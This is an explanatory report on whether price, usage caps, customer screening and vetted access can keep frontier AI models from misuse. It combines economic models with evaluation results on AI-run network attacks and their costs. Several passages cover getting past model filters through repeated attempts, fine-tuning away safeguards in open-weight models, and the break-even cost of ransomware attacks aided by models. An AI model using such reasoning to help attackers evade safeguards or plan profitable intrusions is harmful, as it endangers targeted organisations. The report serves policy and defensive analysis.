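# Price, Quotas, Customer Screening and Vetted Access as Controls on the Misuse of Frontier AI Models

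## What are the four controls, and what is each meant to stop?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The company that runs one over the internet decides who may use it and on what terms. Most customers want help with software, documents or research, but a few want help with fraud, break-ins or weapons. Besides training the model to refuse harmful requests, the company can charge a high price, cap how much each customer uses, check who its customers are, or admit only people and organisations it has vetted. None of these ideas began with AI. Banks check identities, email services cap how much an account can send, and sellers of synthetic DNA look into who is ordering. All four controls depend on the AI model staying on computers the company controls.

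### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Running the model to produce an answer or carry out a task is called inference. With a hosted model, the file stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers send and receive text through an app or an API, which lets their own software call the model. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can meter it, store it, refuse it, or close the account that sent it.

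An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. The developer never sees the requests and cannot recall the copies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty controls on inference, finds that fine-tuning (a short round of further training) removes the safeguards inside the model, although controls on the platform around it can persist.

A hosted model can become an open one by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before a planned release of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. A developer cannot apply prices, quotas or bans to leaked copies.

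Providers charge for inference by the token, which is roughly three quarters of an English word, with separate rates for what the customer sends (input) and what the model produces (output). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A 600-word page from Astra therefore costs about three cents. Long tasks cost more than the length of their output suggests, because an AI agent sends its accumulated material back through the model at each step. Discounts on repeated ("cached") input reduce this extra cost. OpenAI's price sheet for the previous Astra model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists fresh input at $10 per million tokens and cached input at $1.

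### What each control limits

A price barrier is a price high enough that some would-be users do not buy. It requires no knowledge of a customer's identity or purpose, which makes it cheap to run but also crude, since willingness to pay depends on how rich a user is and how much they expect to gain. It is meant to stop misuse with margins so thin that a few cents more per attempt turns a profit into a loss.

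A quota limits how much one account or organisation may use a model in a given period. It is meant to stop harms that grow with volume, such as bulk spam, and harms that take many attempts. Someone who needs a hundred attempts to get one harmful answer past a filter would need ten days at ten attempts a day, which gives the provider's staff more time to notice. But because the cap applies to each account, it works less well when one person can easily hold several.

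Customer screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, limits who can use a service. The provider checks who a customer is, who owns it and whether it is barred, before or during service. Screening is meant to stop customers whose identity shows that they should be refused, such as a sanctioned firm or a customer the provider previously banned under another name. Ansari points out that scale makes screening harder for inference than for AI training. Training involves large, identifiable customers who commit to long computing jobs, whereas inference involves many small requests, often generated by software.

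Vetted access gives approved people or organisations a model, or relaxed safeguards, that other customers do not get. It is meant to keep the most dangerous capabilities from anyone who has not shown a good reason to have them. For example, in Daybreak, a programme for security work, OpenAI assesses applicants on their identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Approved users can then turn on reduced refusals for a particular request.

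Ordinary safeguards work on the content of requests more than on the customer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives fine-tuning, input and output filters, and usage monitoring as examples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a safeguard of this type that sent potentially high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. Filters can miss misuse, though, because a request to find the exploitable flaw in a piece of software can read the same whether it comes from the firm that maintains the software or from a gang that plans to extort that firm.

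The four controls help with that blind spot to different degrees. A quota limits how many times a customer can try to get past a filter. Screening links activity flagged by monitoring to a real name, so that a ban has consequences for the customer. Vetting gives the provider grounds for relaxing a filter. Price helps least, because it reduces the number of customers but gives the provider almost no information about those who remain.

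Anthropic combines vetting and filters in its current models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Both have the same prices, $8 and $40 per million tokens, so price does not keep the public away from Mythos. Monitoring continues after approval, as customers must by default accept 30 days of data retention for safety purposes, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

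### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the company feared fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), in November. The staged release gave OpenAI nine months to study the risks, but it did not keep the technology secret. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2; those at one university decided against publishing, and those at the other published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people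 could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released them. OpenAI also tried vetted access on a very small scale, giving a few research partners the larger models early under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

Staged release controls only the timing, so OpenAI had nothing left to adjust once the last file was public. For GPT-3, in June 2020, the company kept the weights and sold access through an API instead. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: revenue would pay for research, the models were too expensive for most organisations to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse, which it could not do after an open release. The service began as a private beta for approved customers and uses. Before an application could go live, OpenAI asked how open-ended and how risky it was, and who its end users were. OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021, crediting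 progress with safeguards, including a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021).

OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3 suggests that limits designed in advance can miss the misuse that actually occurs. By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It already routinely used token quotas and rate limits alongside its review of each use. But its guidelines and detection had initially centred on risks such as misleading political content, and it also encountered much misuse it had not planned for, including spam for dubious medical products. It had capped the length of each output because it expected long fake articles, but a pilot study then found that such caps had little effect on violations of its rules.

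Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) gives a general account of this practice. The developer lets people use a system without giving them a copy, so that dangerous capabilities do not spread while safe ones remain available. The developer must restrict how people use the system, and users must be unable to undo the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Hosting the system in the cloud prevents users from undoing the restrictions and lets the provider adjust them, since it can monitor use, set quotas, sort users into tiers and revoke access. GPT-2 does not qualify as structured access because OpenAI published its weights, and anyone who downloaded them could modify the model.

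In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sell their most capable released models to the general public, with safeguards that restrict the most dangerous uses. They offer less restricted versions only to vetted applicants, through programmes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this pattern at both companies in June.

### Four misusers

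Solaiman and colleagues sorted the likely misusers of GPT-2 by skill and resources, from curious amateurs through competent programmers to state-sponsored groups. For access controls, skill and resources matter less than how much model use a misuser needs and what success is worth to them. The four examples below differ widely on both. Their usage volumes and gains are round numbers assumed to show scale, and their bills are based on prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

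| Misuser | Assumed model use | Bill | What success is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass spammer or scammer | 1 million messages of 150 words (output only) | $8,000 | $10,000, if one recipient in 10,000 loses $100 |
| Ransomware crew | 500 million tokens per target, nine tenths of them input | $5,600 | $500,000 for one ransom |
| Small group seeking a biological weapon | 10 million tokens, half of them input | $240 | No money value; the group wants the harm itself |
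| State agency | 100 billion tokens a year, nine tenths of them input | $1.1 million | Intelligence or military advantage |

The spammer earns very little per message and needs to send many. On these figures, a 25% price rise would eliminate the profit. But the same million messages would cost only $2,000 on GPT-6.2 Sol, so a high price on the best model matters to the spammer only if cheaper models write noticeably worse scams.

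A ransomware crew breaks into an organisation's computers, locks or steals its data, and demands payment. The crew's bill for model use is about 1% of the ransom. Even if only one target in ten pays, the price would have to rise about ninefold before the crew lost money on model use. The crew needs skill from a frontier model more than volume. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for an already disclosed weakness in the core of Windows. A quota loose enough for a working programmer would probably allow that much use, so stopping the crew would depend mostly on safeguards, screening and vetting.

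A price or a quota would hardly affect the group seeking a biological weapon. Its use looks like a keen student's, and screening may find no criminal record among its members. A single failure in this case could also kill the most people. A provider therefore has reason to put the riskiest biology behind vetting even when almost everyone who asks about it is harmless.

A state agency can pay any commercial price, wait out any quota and present itself as a respectable organisation. Solaiman and colleagues found such actors the hardest to observe, and OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. A state can also run its own models. Ansari rates none of the twenty controls as adequate against a highly capable state that does so. Detecting a state that poses as an ordinary customer is a separate problem, and possibly an easier one.

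### Harm after displacement

A provider that closes 1,000 spam accounts reduces misuse of its own service, but the public may receive just as much spam if the spammers move elsewhere. This is called displacement: people who are blocked from one model or method switch to another. A control reduces misuse overall only if total harm is lower after they switch.

A little algebra makes the test concrete. Let *H* be the harm that a control blocks at one provider. Let *d* be the share of that harm whose authors move elsewhere, and *e* how effective they are there compared with before. The harm that the control prevents is then

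*H* × (1 − *d* × *e*).

If nine in ten of the spammers move to an open-weight model that serves them 80% as well, the control has prevented 28% of the harm, even though the provider has removed every account. The control can even increase harm. A misuser who leaves a hosted model may lose some capability but also escapes its filters and monitoring, and for some purposes a weaker, unmonitored model is more useful. How often that happens depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

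Counts of banned accounts are therefore weak evidence. They rise both when detection improves and when more misusers arrive. They understate what the controls achieve because they leave out anyone whom a price or an identity check put off before signing up. They also give a spammer the same weight as a group seeking a biological weapon. OpenAI's enforcement did stop hundreds of actors by 2022, but it is not clear from that number where they went afterwards.

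The total also has to include harm that a control causes. If a hospital's security team cannot afford a model or fails the vetting, flaws that the ransomware crew can use stay unfixed.

Displacement weakens some controls more than others. The spammer has many adequate substitutes, so *e* is close to 1 and most of the blocked harm happens anyway. For the biological group, *e* could be close to zero, and vetting would keep nearly all of its value, as long as the group cannot get the expertise it lacks from another model or person.

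## Whom does a high price or a ration keep out, in theory?

When more people want a service than its provider can or will serve, some go without. Economists have mostly studied this problem for goods such as food and housing, where the worry is that people in need miss out. With a frontier model, a second worry is that people who would misuse it get access. The older theory still helps because it shows whom a price or a ration favours.

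### Price against equal shares

The economist Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared selling a fixed supply at the price where demand equals supply with giving everyone an equal ration at a price low enough to deter nobody. He judged both against an ideal in which the amount a person gets depends on need and not on income. No government can hand out these ideal amounts, because it cannot observe each person's need.

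In the model, a person's demand at price *p* is

*x* = *A* − *B* × *λ* × *p* + *ε*

where *A* and *B* are constants and *ε* is the person's need compared with the average. The term *λ* measures how much an extra dollar matters to the person, so it is high for the poor and low for the rich, with an average of 1. The ideal gives each person the average supply per head plus *ε*. An equal ration ignores need, so its error, measured as the average squared gap from the ideal, is the variance of *ε*. A price responds to need but also to income, and its error is *B*²*p*² times the variance of *λ*. The advantage of price over rationing is the difference:

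Var(*ε*) − *B*²*p*² × Var(*λ*)

Price therefore does better when needs differ widely and incomes are similar, and rationing does better when needs are similar and incomes are unequal.

Rationing compares better with price as the model gets scarcer. Suppose a provider has 100 hours of model use a month for each customer. Half the customers need 30 hours more than average and half need 30 fewer, so the ideal amounts are 130 and 70. Half of each group are rich (*λ* = 0.5) and half are poor (*λ* = 1.5). An equal ration leaves everyone 30 hours from the ideal. If average demand for a free service would be 140 hours, the price has to cut it by 40, and the rich cut 20 hours while the poor cut 60. Everyone ends up 20 hours from the ideal, so price does better than the ration. If average demand would be 180 hours, the price has to cut it by 80, and everyone ends up 40 hours from the ideal, so the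 ration does better. Under that price, a rich customer with little need gets 110 hours, more than the 90 that a poor customer with great need gets.

Weitzman infers need from how much people buy compared with others on the same income, so a fraudster who is eager to buy would count as needy. A price favours people who are eager or rich, whatever their intentions. The income effect counts against price in Weitzman's problem, but it could be useful here if misusers were poorer than everyone else. A charge of several thousand dollars would probably stop a teenager with a grudge, but it would not stop an established ransomware crew. An equal ration doesn't separate misusers from honest customers either, but it does limit how much the richest and most eager misuser can do with one account.

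A ration has this effect only if customers cannot sell their shares. Weitzman accepts that trade in ration tickets benefits both buyer and seller, but points out that it does not necessarily get more of the good to those who need it most. If customers resell model access, ability to pay again determines who gets it, and the provider no longer knows who the user is. *Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity to those* (1996), which extends Weitzman's model, finds that the cost of distributing a good under a no-resale rule makes rationing less efficient.

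### Which misusers leave when the price rises?

How much a misuser will pay depends on what else they could do. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Let *Y* be the gain from the offence, *c* the chance of conviction and *F* the punishment expressed in money. The expected utility of the offence is

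*c* × *U*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *c*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* converts money into utility. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to *Y* − *cF*. If the offence also requires paying a price *P* for a model, the person goes ahead as long as

*Y* − *P* − *cF* > the value of the best alternative.

Raising the price by $10,000 deters as much as raising the chance of conviction by one percentage point when the punishment is equivalent to $1 million. The price increase may deter somewhat more, because offenders are certain to pay it. Becker shows that if offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, as judges commonly report, they must like risk, meaning they would rather face a gamble than a sure payment of the same average size.

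A misuser's best alternative to a hosted frontier model may be to commit the same offence with a different model. The misuser will therefore pay no more for the hosted model than the extra gain it brings over that alternative, which can be far less than the total gain from the crime. This weakens price as a safeguard, because the misusers who leave most readily include those with a good substitute, and their departure prevents little harm.

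Whether a price rise leaves the provider with a cleaner set of customers depends on who else leaves. Let *m* be the fraction of misusers who drop out and *l* the fraction of legitimate users who do. The ratio of misusers to legitimate users is then multiplied by

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *l*)

which is less than 1 only if *m* is greater than *l*. The misusers' share of customers falls only if a larger fraction of misusers than of legitimate users drops out. If customers cut back instead of leaving, the same condition applies to their share of total use.

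The table shows who buys at three prices in a hypothetical market of 10,000 legitimate users and 10 misusers. The legitimate users value a month's access at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. In one case, the misusers each value it at $5,000. In the other, they are spammers whose valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $50.

| Monthly price | Legitimate users | High-value misusers | Their share of customers | Spammers | Their share of customers |
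|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 9,800 | 10 | 0.10% | 6 | 0.06% |
| $50 | 9,500 | 10 | 0.11% | 0 | 0% |
| $500 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.20% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the price from $20 to $500 drives out nearly half the legitimate users but none of the high-value misusers, so the misusers' share of users doubles. The provider would have to charge more than $5,000 to exclude them, but the last legitimate user would leave at $1,000.

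A price of $50 is enough to keep out all the spammers, and proposals to charge postage on email rest on the same reasoning. If $20 just covers the cost of serving a customer, raising the price to $50 drives away 300 legitimate users, who together lose about $4,500 a month in benefit. Raising it to $500 increases the lost benefit among legitimate users who leave to about $1.15 million a month and keeps out no more spammers.

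These valuations are invented, and the result depends on them. It would reverse for misusers who were poorer or less committed than the typical customer. The most important evidence on price as a control is therefore how much an attack costs compared with what it earns.

### Are fewer customers easier to monitor?

A provider could fairly object that the misusers' share is the wrong number to watch, since the harm to victims depends on how many misusers there are and what they do. If the 10 high-value misusers and the 10 spammers are in the same market, there are 16 misusers among 9,816 customers at $20 and 10 among 5,010 at $500. The misusers' share rises from 0.16% to 0.20%, although six misusers have left and total harm has fallen.

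How far total harm falls depends on which misusers left. If a spammer does $1,000 of harm a month and a high-value misuser does $100,000, total harm falls by 0.6% when the spammers leave. It could even rise if the 4,800 legitimate users who left include defenders.

The other part of the objection is that staff can watch a smaller group more closely. Suppose they can examine 500 accounts a month, chosen at random, and always recognise a misuser. At $20 they reach 5% of customers and catch one of the 10 high-value misusers about every two months. At $500 they reach 10% and catch about one a month. The provider could get the same improvement by doubling its staff, without losing customers. In Becker's model, catching a given share of offenders costs more when there are more offences. The price rise leaves the number of high-value misusers unchanged, so it saves only the effort of checking harmless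 accounts.

A better argument for a higher price is that the revenue can pay for monitoring. If examining an account costs $100, a price of $120 pays for examining every customer every month, and 8,800 legitimate users remain. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) similarly argues for taxing AI because a tax can pay for oversight even if firms treat it as a fee and carry on as before. The argument supports a company's own price rise only if the company spends the money on monitoring. In this example, charging more than $120 drives customers away without improving detection.

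### Why a uniform price is not a tax on harm

The Pigouvian tax, which Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, is a standard remedy in economics for activities that hurt third parties. It charges people for the damage that each additional unit of their activity does to others. The tax falls only on people who do damage, and anyone who does a great deal must either pay for it or stop.

A high price for a model differs from such a tax because it charges harmless and harmful use alike. In the example, each of the 5,000 remaining legitimate users pays an extra $480, and so does a misuser who does $100,000 of harm. Pollution taxes often have a milder form of this fault. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry is Not a Tax*, found few if any true taxes on pollution, because governments usually tax an input or product associated with it. Token use tracks harm much less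 closely than fuel use tracks smoke, since nearly all tokens do no damage.

In *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, Diamond (1973) worked out the best uniform surcharge when users do different amounts of harm. If demand depends only on price, the surcharge should equal the average harm per user, weighted by how strongly each user responds to price. A user who would not respond to price gets no weight, however much harm they do.

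In the market with spammers, each extra dollar on the price drives out 10 legitimate users and, on average, a fifth of a spammer. The weighted average harm is therefore about 1/51 of the harm that one spammer does. If each spammer does $1,000 of harm, the best surcharge is about $20, which raises the price to $40 and leaves two of the 10 spammers. Driving out those two would cost legitimate users more than it would save the victims.

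For the high-value misusers, the formula gives a surcharge of zero. Only a price above $5,000 would affect them, but it would also exclude every legitimate user and eliminate about $4.8 million a month of benefit. That could be worthwhile if the 10 misusers together did more harm than that, but it would amount to closing the service.

Diamond adds that the surcharge should be lower still if the most harmful users care little about price but a lot about congestion, which matters when computing capacity is short. Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, teaching notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives an example with two drivers, one who responds to the toll and one who responds to traffic. The best toll is zero even though both drivers do harm, because pricing the first off the road encourages the second to drive more. Similarly,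 an AI provider that priced out ordinary customers could give its remaining misusers faster service.

Petrol taxes give some idea of how poorly a uniform charge can perform in practice. In *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2018) studied pollution from vehicles with different emissions, whose drivers respond differently to price. They found that even the best uniform petrol tax removed less than a third of the economic loss from pollution. Petrol is also a favourable case, because drivers of dirtier vehicles respond substantially more to fuel prices, according to *Gasoline Taxation and Air Pollution*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The most harmful users of a frontier model, by contrast, may well respond least to its price.

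To charge by use, the provider would have to know which requests lead to harm, and how much, before billing. Faivre and Cen include cyberattacks among the harms that are hard to price this way, because nobody can reliably forecast which capabilities attackers will exploit or who the attackers will be. If the provider knew a request was harmful, it could refuse it. It could instead put a surcharge on all security work, but then defenders would pay as much as attackers. To charge by customer, the provider would first have to screen customers to learn who they are and how risky they are.

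A deposit avoids part of this problem, because the provider needs to identify misuse only after it happens. Suppose each customer deposits $1,000 and loses it if the provider confirms misuse. At 5% annual interest, an honest customer gives up about $4 a month and runs a small risk of a mistaken finding. A misuser with a 50% chance of being caught in a month expects to lose $500, so a deposit is much closer to a tax on harm than a flat price is. But to deter someone who gains $5,000 a month at those odds, the deposit would have to exceed $10,000, which many honest customers could not afford to tie up.

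### Caps suit harm that rises steeply

A provider that sets a price has to guess how much use will follow. In Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), a planner must choose between fixing a price and fixing a quantity before knowing everyone's costs. With full information the two would work equally well, because for any quantity there is a price that produces it. Under uncertainty, one can work better than the other. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is inefficient, because some could spare them more cheaply than others. But it is better than offering a price per flight and seeing how many turn up, since too few would be disastrous and any extra would be useless.

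Weitzman wrote his formula for useful products, such as clean air. To apply it to misuse, let *v* be how fast the value of an extra unit of use falls as customers use more, and let *h* be how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. Let *σ*² be the variance of the provider's error about what an extra unit is worth to customers. The advantage of a price over a cap is then

*σ*² × (*v* − *h*) / (2*v*²)

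and a cap is better whenever *h* is greater than *v*.

Suppose the provider's estimate of what a unit is worth to customers is typically $10 too high or too low, and that this value falls by $1 with each extra unit. Under a price, use then ends up 10 units above or below plan, and the freedom to adjust is worth $50 on average to customers. These swings also add expected harm, because the extra units in an unexpectedly busy month do more harm than the missing units in an unexpectedly quiet month would have done. If the harm from an extra unit rises by 25 cents with each unit, the swings add $12.50 of expected harm, and a price is better than a cap. If it rises by $4 with each unit, they add $200, and a cap is better by $150.

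Spam is close to the flat case, because the millionth message does roughly as much harm as the first. Harm rises steeply when it depends on crossing a threshold, such as when an attack usually takes 1,000 attempts to succeed. A price that the provider expects to limit a customer to 500 attempts could result in 200 or 2,000, whereas a cap of 500 limits the customer to 500 however much the attempts are worth to them. A cap is therefore better than a price for this kind of harm, but neither would do much against a group that needs to use the model as little as the one seeking a biological weapon.

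In the basic formula, uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the choice between a price and a ration, because it affects both equally. It does matter if harm and demand rise together. For example, when a serious software flaw becomes public, attackers have more to gain from a model just when their use of it is most dangerous. Their use would then grow under a fixed price, so Weitzman's result for correlated uncertainties favours a fixed quantity.

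The case for a price is stronger when there are many independent users. In Weitzman's version with several producers, a price leads those with high costs to cut back and those with low costs to carry on, whereas fixed individual targets don't adjust for these differences. The same would be true of thousands of ordinary customers with different needs for a model. But this reasoning applies only if the total is all that matters, which is roughly true for spam but not for an attack in which one customer crosses a threshold, because restraint by other customers does not offset it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* concludes that tradable permits are never the most efficient choice when the benefit of controlling one thing does not depend on control of the others. If each customer's harm depends mainly on that customer's own use, each should therefore have a fixed cap that cannot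 be transferred.

### Hurdles that cost misusers more

A provider can also require something other than money, such as a form, a waiting period or proof of identity. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) analyses such hurdles in welfare programmes, where the government wants to help people in need but cannot always tell them from impostors. The most extreme hurdle it considers is an "ordeal", a burden that produces nothing of value in itself. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of utility from a benefit and another would gain 10. A tedious procedure that takes 11 units of utility from each would deter only the second.

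A hurdle such as a long form works when the people a programme is meant for have more to gain from it than others do. With a frontier model, the people the hurdle is meant to keep out may have more to gain. A criminal who expects to make $5,000 will fill in a long form that a curious student will abandon. A hurdle that takes everyone the same effort therefore has the same fault as a uniform price, and it raises no revenue.

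The better hurdles burden impostors much more than they burden the intended recipients. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention paying for treatment only in hospital, which is little burden for people ill enough to want to be there. For a model provider, a waiting period can have a similar effect. A three-day wait is trivial for a customer who keeps the account for two years, but a spammer whose accounts the provider closes after a week each would spend three days in every ten waiting. Proof of identity may take an honest customer a few minutes, but it can deprive a misuser of anonymity, unless they can easily use someone else's name.

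The provider can also change what it offers so that it appeals less to the people it wants to keep out. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a $5,000 cash benefit for people who already spend $2,000 a year on basic housing. Some claimants are impostors with hidden income who live in better homes. If the government replaces $2,000 of the cash with basic housing, the intended recipients lose nothing, but the benefit is worth less to the impostors. Safeguards on a public model work the same way. The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.2 make it much less useful to an attacker but barely affect a novelist.

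Nichols and Zeckhauser also show that the best restriction is usually tight enough to inconvenience the intended recipients slightly. The first small departure from what those recipients would have chosen barely hurts them, while impostors are already far from what they want and lose more with each further tightening. A filter or application form that never inconveniences a legitimate user is probably too loose.

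They warn that their examples probably overstate the gains, because the examples include only two types of person. When people vary continuously, any workable restrictions let some impostors through and turn away some of the people they were meant to serve. Security work is a hard case because a filter or a cap hinders defenders and attackers about equally. A hurdle can separate them only by using something other than their requests, such as a verifiable employer or a record of past work.

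## How much does an AI-run attack cost, and could price deter it?

A price deters a profit-seeking attacker only if paying it would use up most of what the attack is likely to earn. The best public figures on cost are for break-ins to computer networks and come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models. Earnings are easiest to estimate for ransomware, because insurers' surveys, police and firms that trace payments all provide figures.

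### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

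Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected organisations in April 2026, was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By late July, four publicly released hosted models had finished, the best two in 7 and 6 of 10 attempts. An open-weight model, Kimi K3, had also finished, in 1 of 10 attempts, in a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

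Real networks are usually harder targets. The simulated one has no defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure there was a way to complete the attack. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. Defences would probably also raise the cost of an attack, since an alarm can end an attempt partway through and staying hidden takes extra work.

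The size of the budget greatly affects the results. AISI and the security company Irregular found that success on shorter hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. In the simulated network, the strongest models were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. But more tokens do not make up for a lack of ability. The open-weight GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

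### What the runs cost

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported what some of these runs cost. An attempt that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, compared with $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, both open-weight models. None of these models completed the range, so these are the costs of long, partly successful attempts. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

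The $85 Opus bill is lower than Anthropic's standard prices would imply. Opus costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so 100 million tokens of fresh input would cost $500. Most of the tokens were probably repeated input, billed at the lower cached rate.

Shorter tasks cost a few dollars. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports costs for Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles from professional competitions. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of them at $1.16 per solved puzzle, and most of the other models that solved a substantial share spent between $1 and $4. AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out how a program functions without its source code. The model took under 11 minutes and $1.73 to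 complete a task that took an expert about 12 hours (quoted in Crosley, 2026, *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*).

The day after AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) gave a much higher figure of $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. Breunig had multiplied the budget of 100 million tokens by $125 per million, the model's price for output. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the budget covers what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent reads far more than it writes, and $12,500 is therefore the most that an attempt could have cost. Crosley, who had repeated the figure in April, corrected it in October to an estimated few hundred dollars by scaling up the $85 Opus run to Mythos Preview's prices.

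Those prices have since fallen by about two thirds. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. By early October Anthropic listed the model's successors, Mythos 5 and 5.1, at $10 and $50, and in November it released Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40. The table applies Breunig's and Crosley's methods to each price. The scaled estimates assume that a Mythos model uses the same ratio of input to output tokens as Opus did, with the same discounts.

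| Model | Date | Input / output price per million tokens | 100 million tokens, all at the output price | Scaled from the $85 Opus run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 / $125 | $12,500 | $425 |
| Mythos 5 and 5.1 | By October 2026 | $10 / $50 | $5,000 | $170 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $4,000 | $136 |

A faster version of Mythos 5.2 costs twice as much, which is still well below the April price. The price of Mythos Preview didn't test whether price deters misuse, because Anthropic chose who could use the model and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. Anthropic's selection of users had already excluded any misusers the price might have deterred.

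### The break-even price of an attack

The cost of one attempt means little without the chance that it works. Let *C* be the cost of an attempt, *s* the chance of success and *V* what a success is worth to the attacker. Then

expected cost per success = *C* / *s*

If each attempt costs $425, a completed attack costs about $1,400 with Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and about $700 with the newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20 hours of work. By Breunig's estimate, the model would have cost more than $41,000 per success, far more than the expert.

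An attempt is worth making if *s* × *V* is greater than *C*, so

break-even price = *s* × *V*

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, provide numbers for one kind of attacker. They describe a ransomware crew of about ten people that attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. It makes about 200 attempts a year. Multiplying the estimated odds of getting through each stage gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds technically, meaning that the crew has stolen and locked the victim's data. About 30% of those victims then pay, and the average payment is $550,000, so a technical success is worth $165,000 on average. The break-even price is

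0.064 × $165,000 = $10,560 per attempt

which is about 124 times the cost of an $85 run. Even the $5,600 per target that the first section assumed for such a crew, with no discount for repeated input, is only about half the break-even price.

Over a year, the crew would collect about four ransoms worth $2.1 million in total and spend $17,000 on 200 runs at $85 each. For the price of the model alone to cancel out that revenue, Anthropic would have had to charge about $620 per million input tokens and $3,100 per million output tokens for Opus. At those prices, a software developer who now spends $100 a month would pay $12,400.

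The 6.4% and the $85 come from different settings. The 6.4% is an estimate for human crews who get little or no help from AI and face ordinary company defences, while the $85 is the price of an AI run against a network with no defenders, by a model that did not finish. A stronger model might cost more per attempt but also succeed more often, which would raise the break-even price, to $16,500 at a success rate of 10%. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

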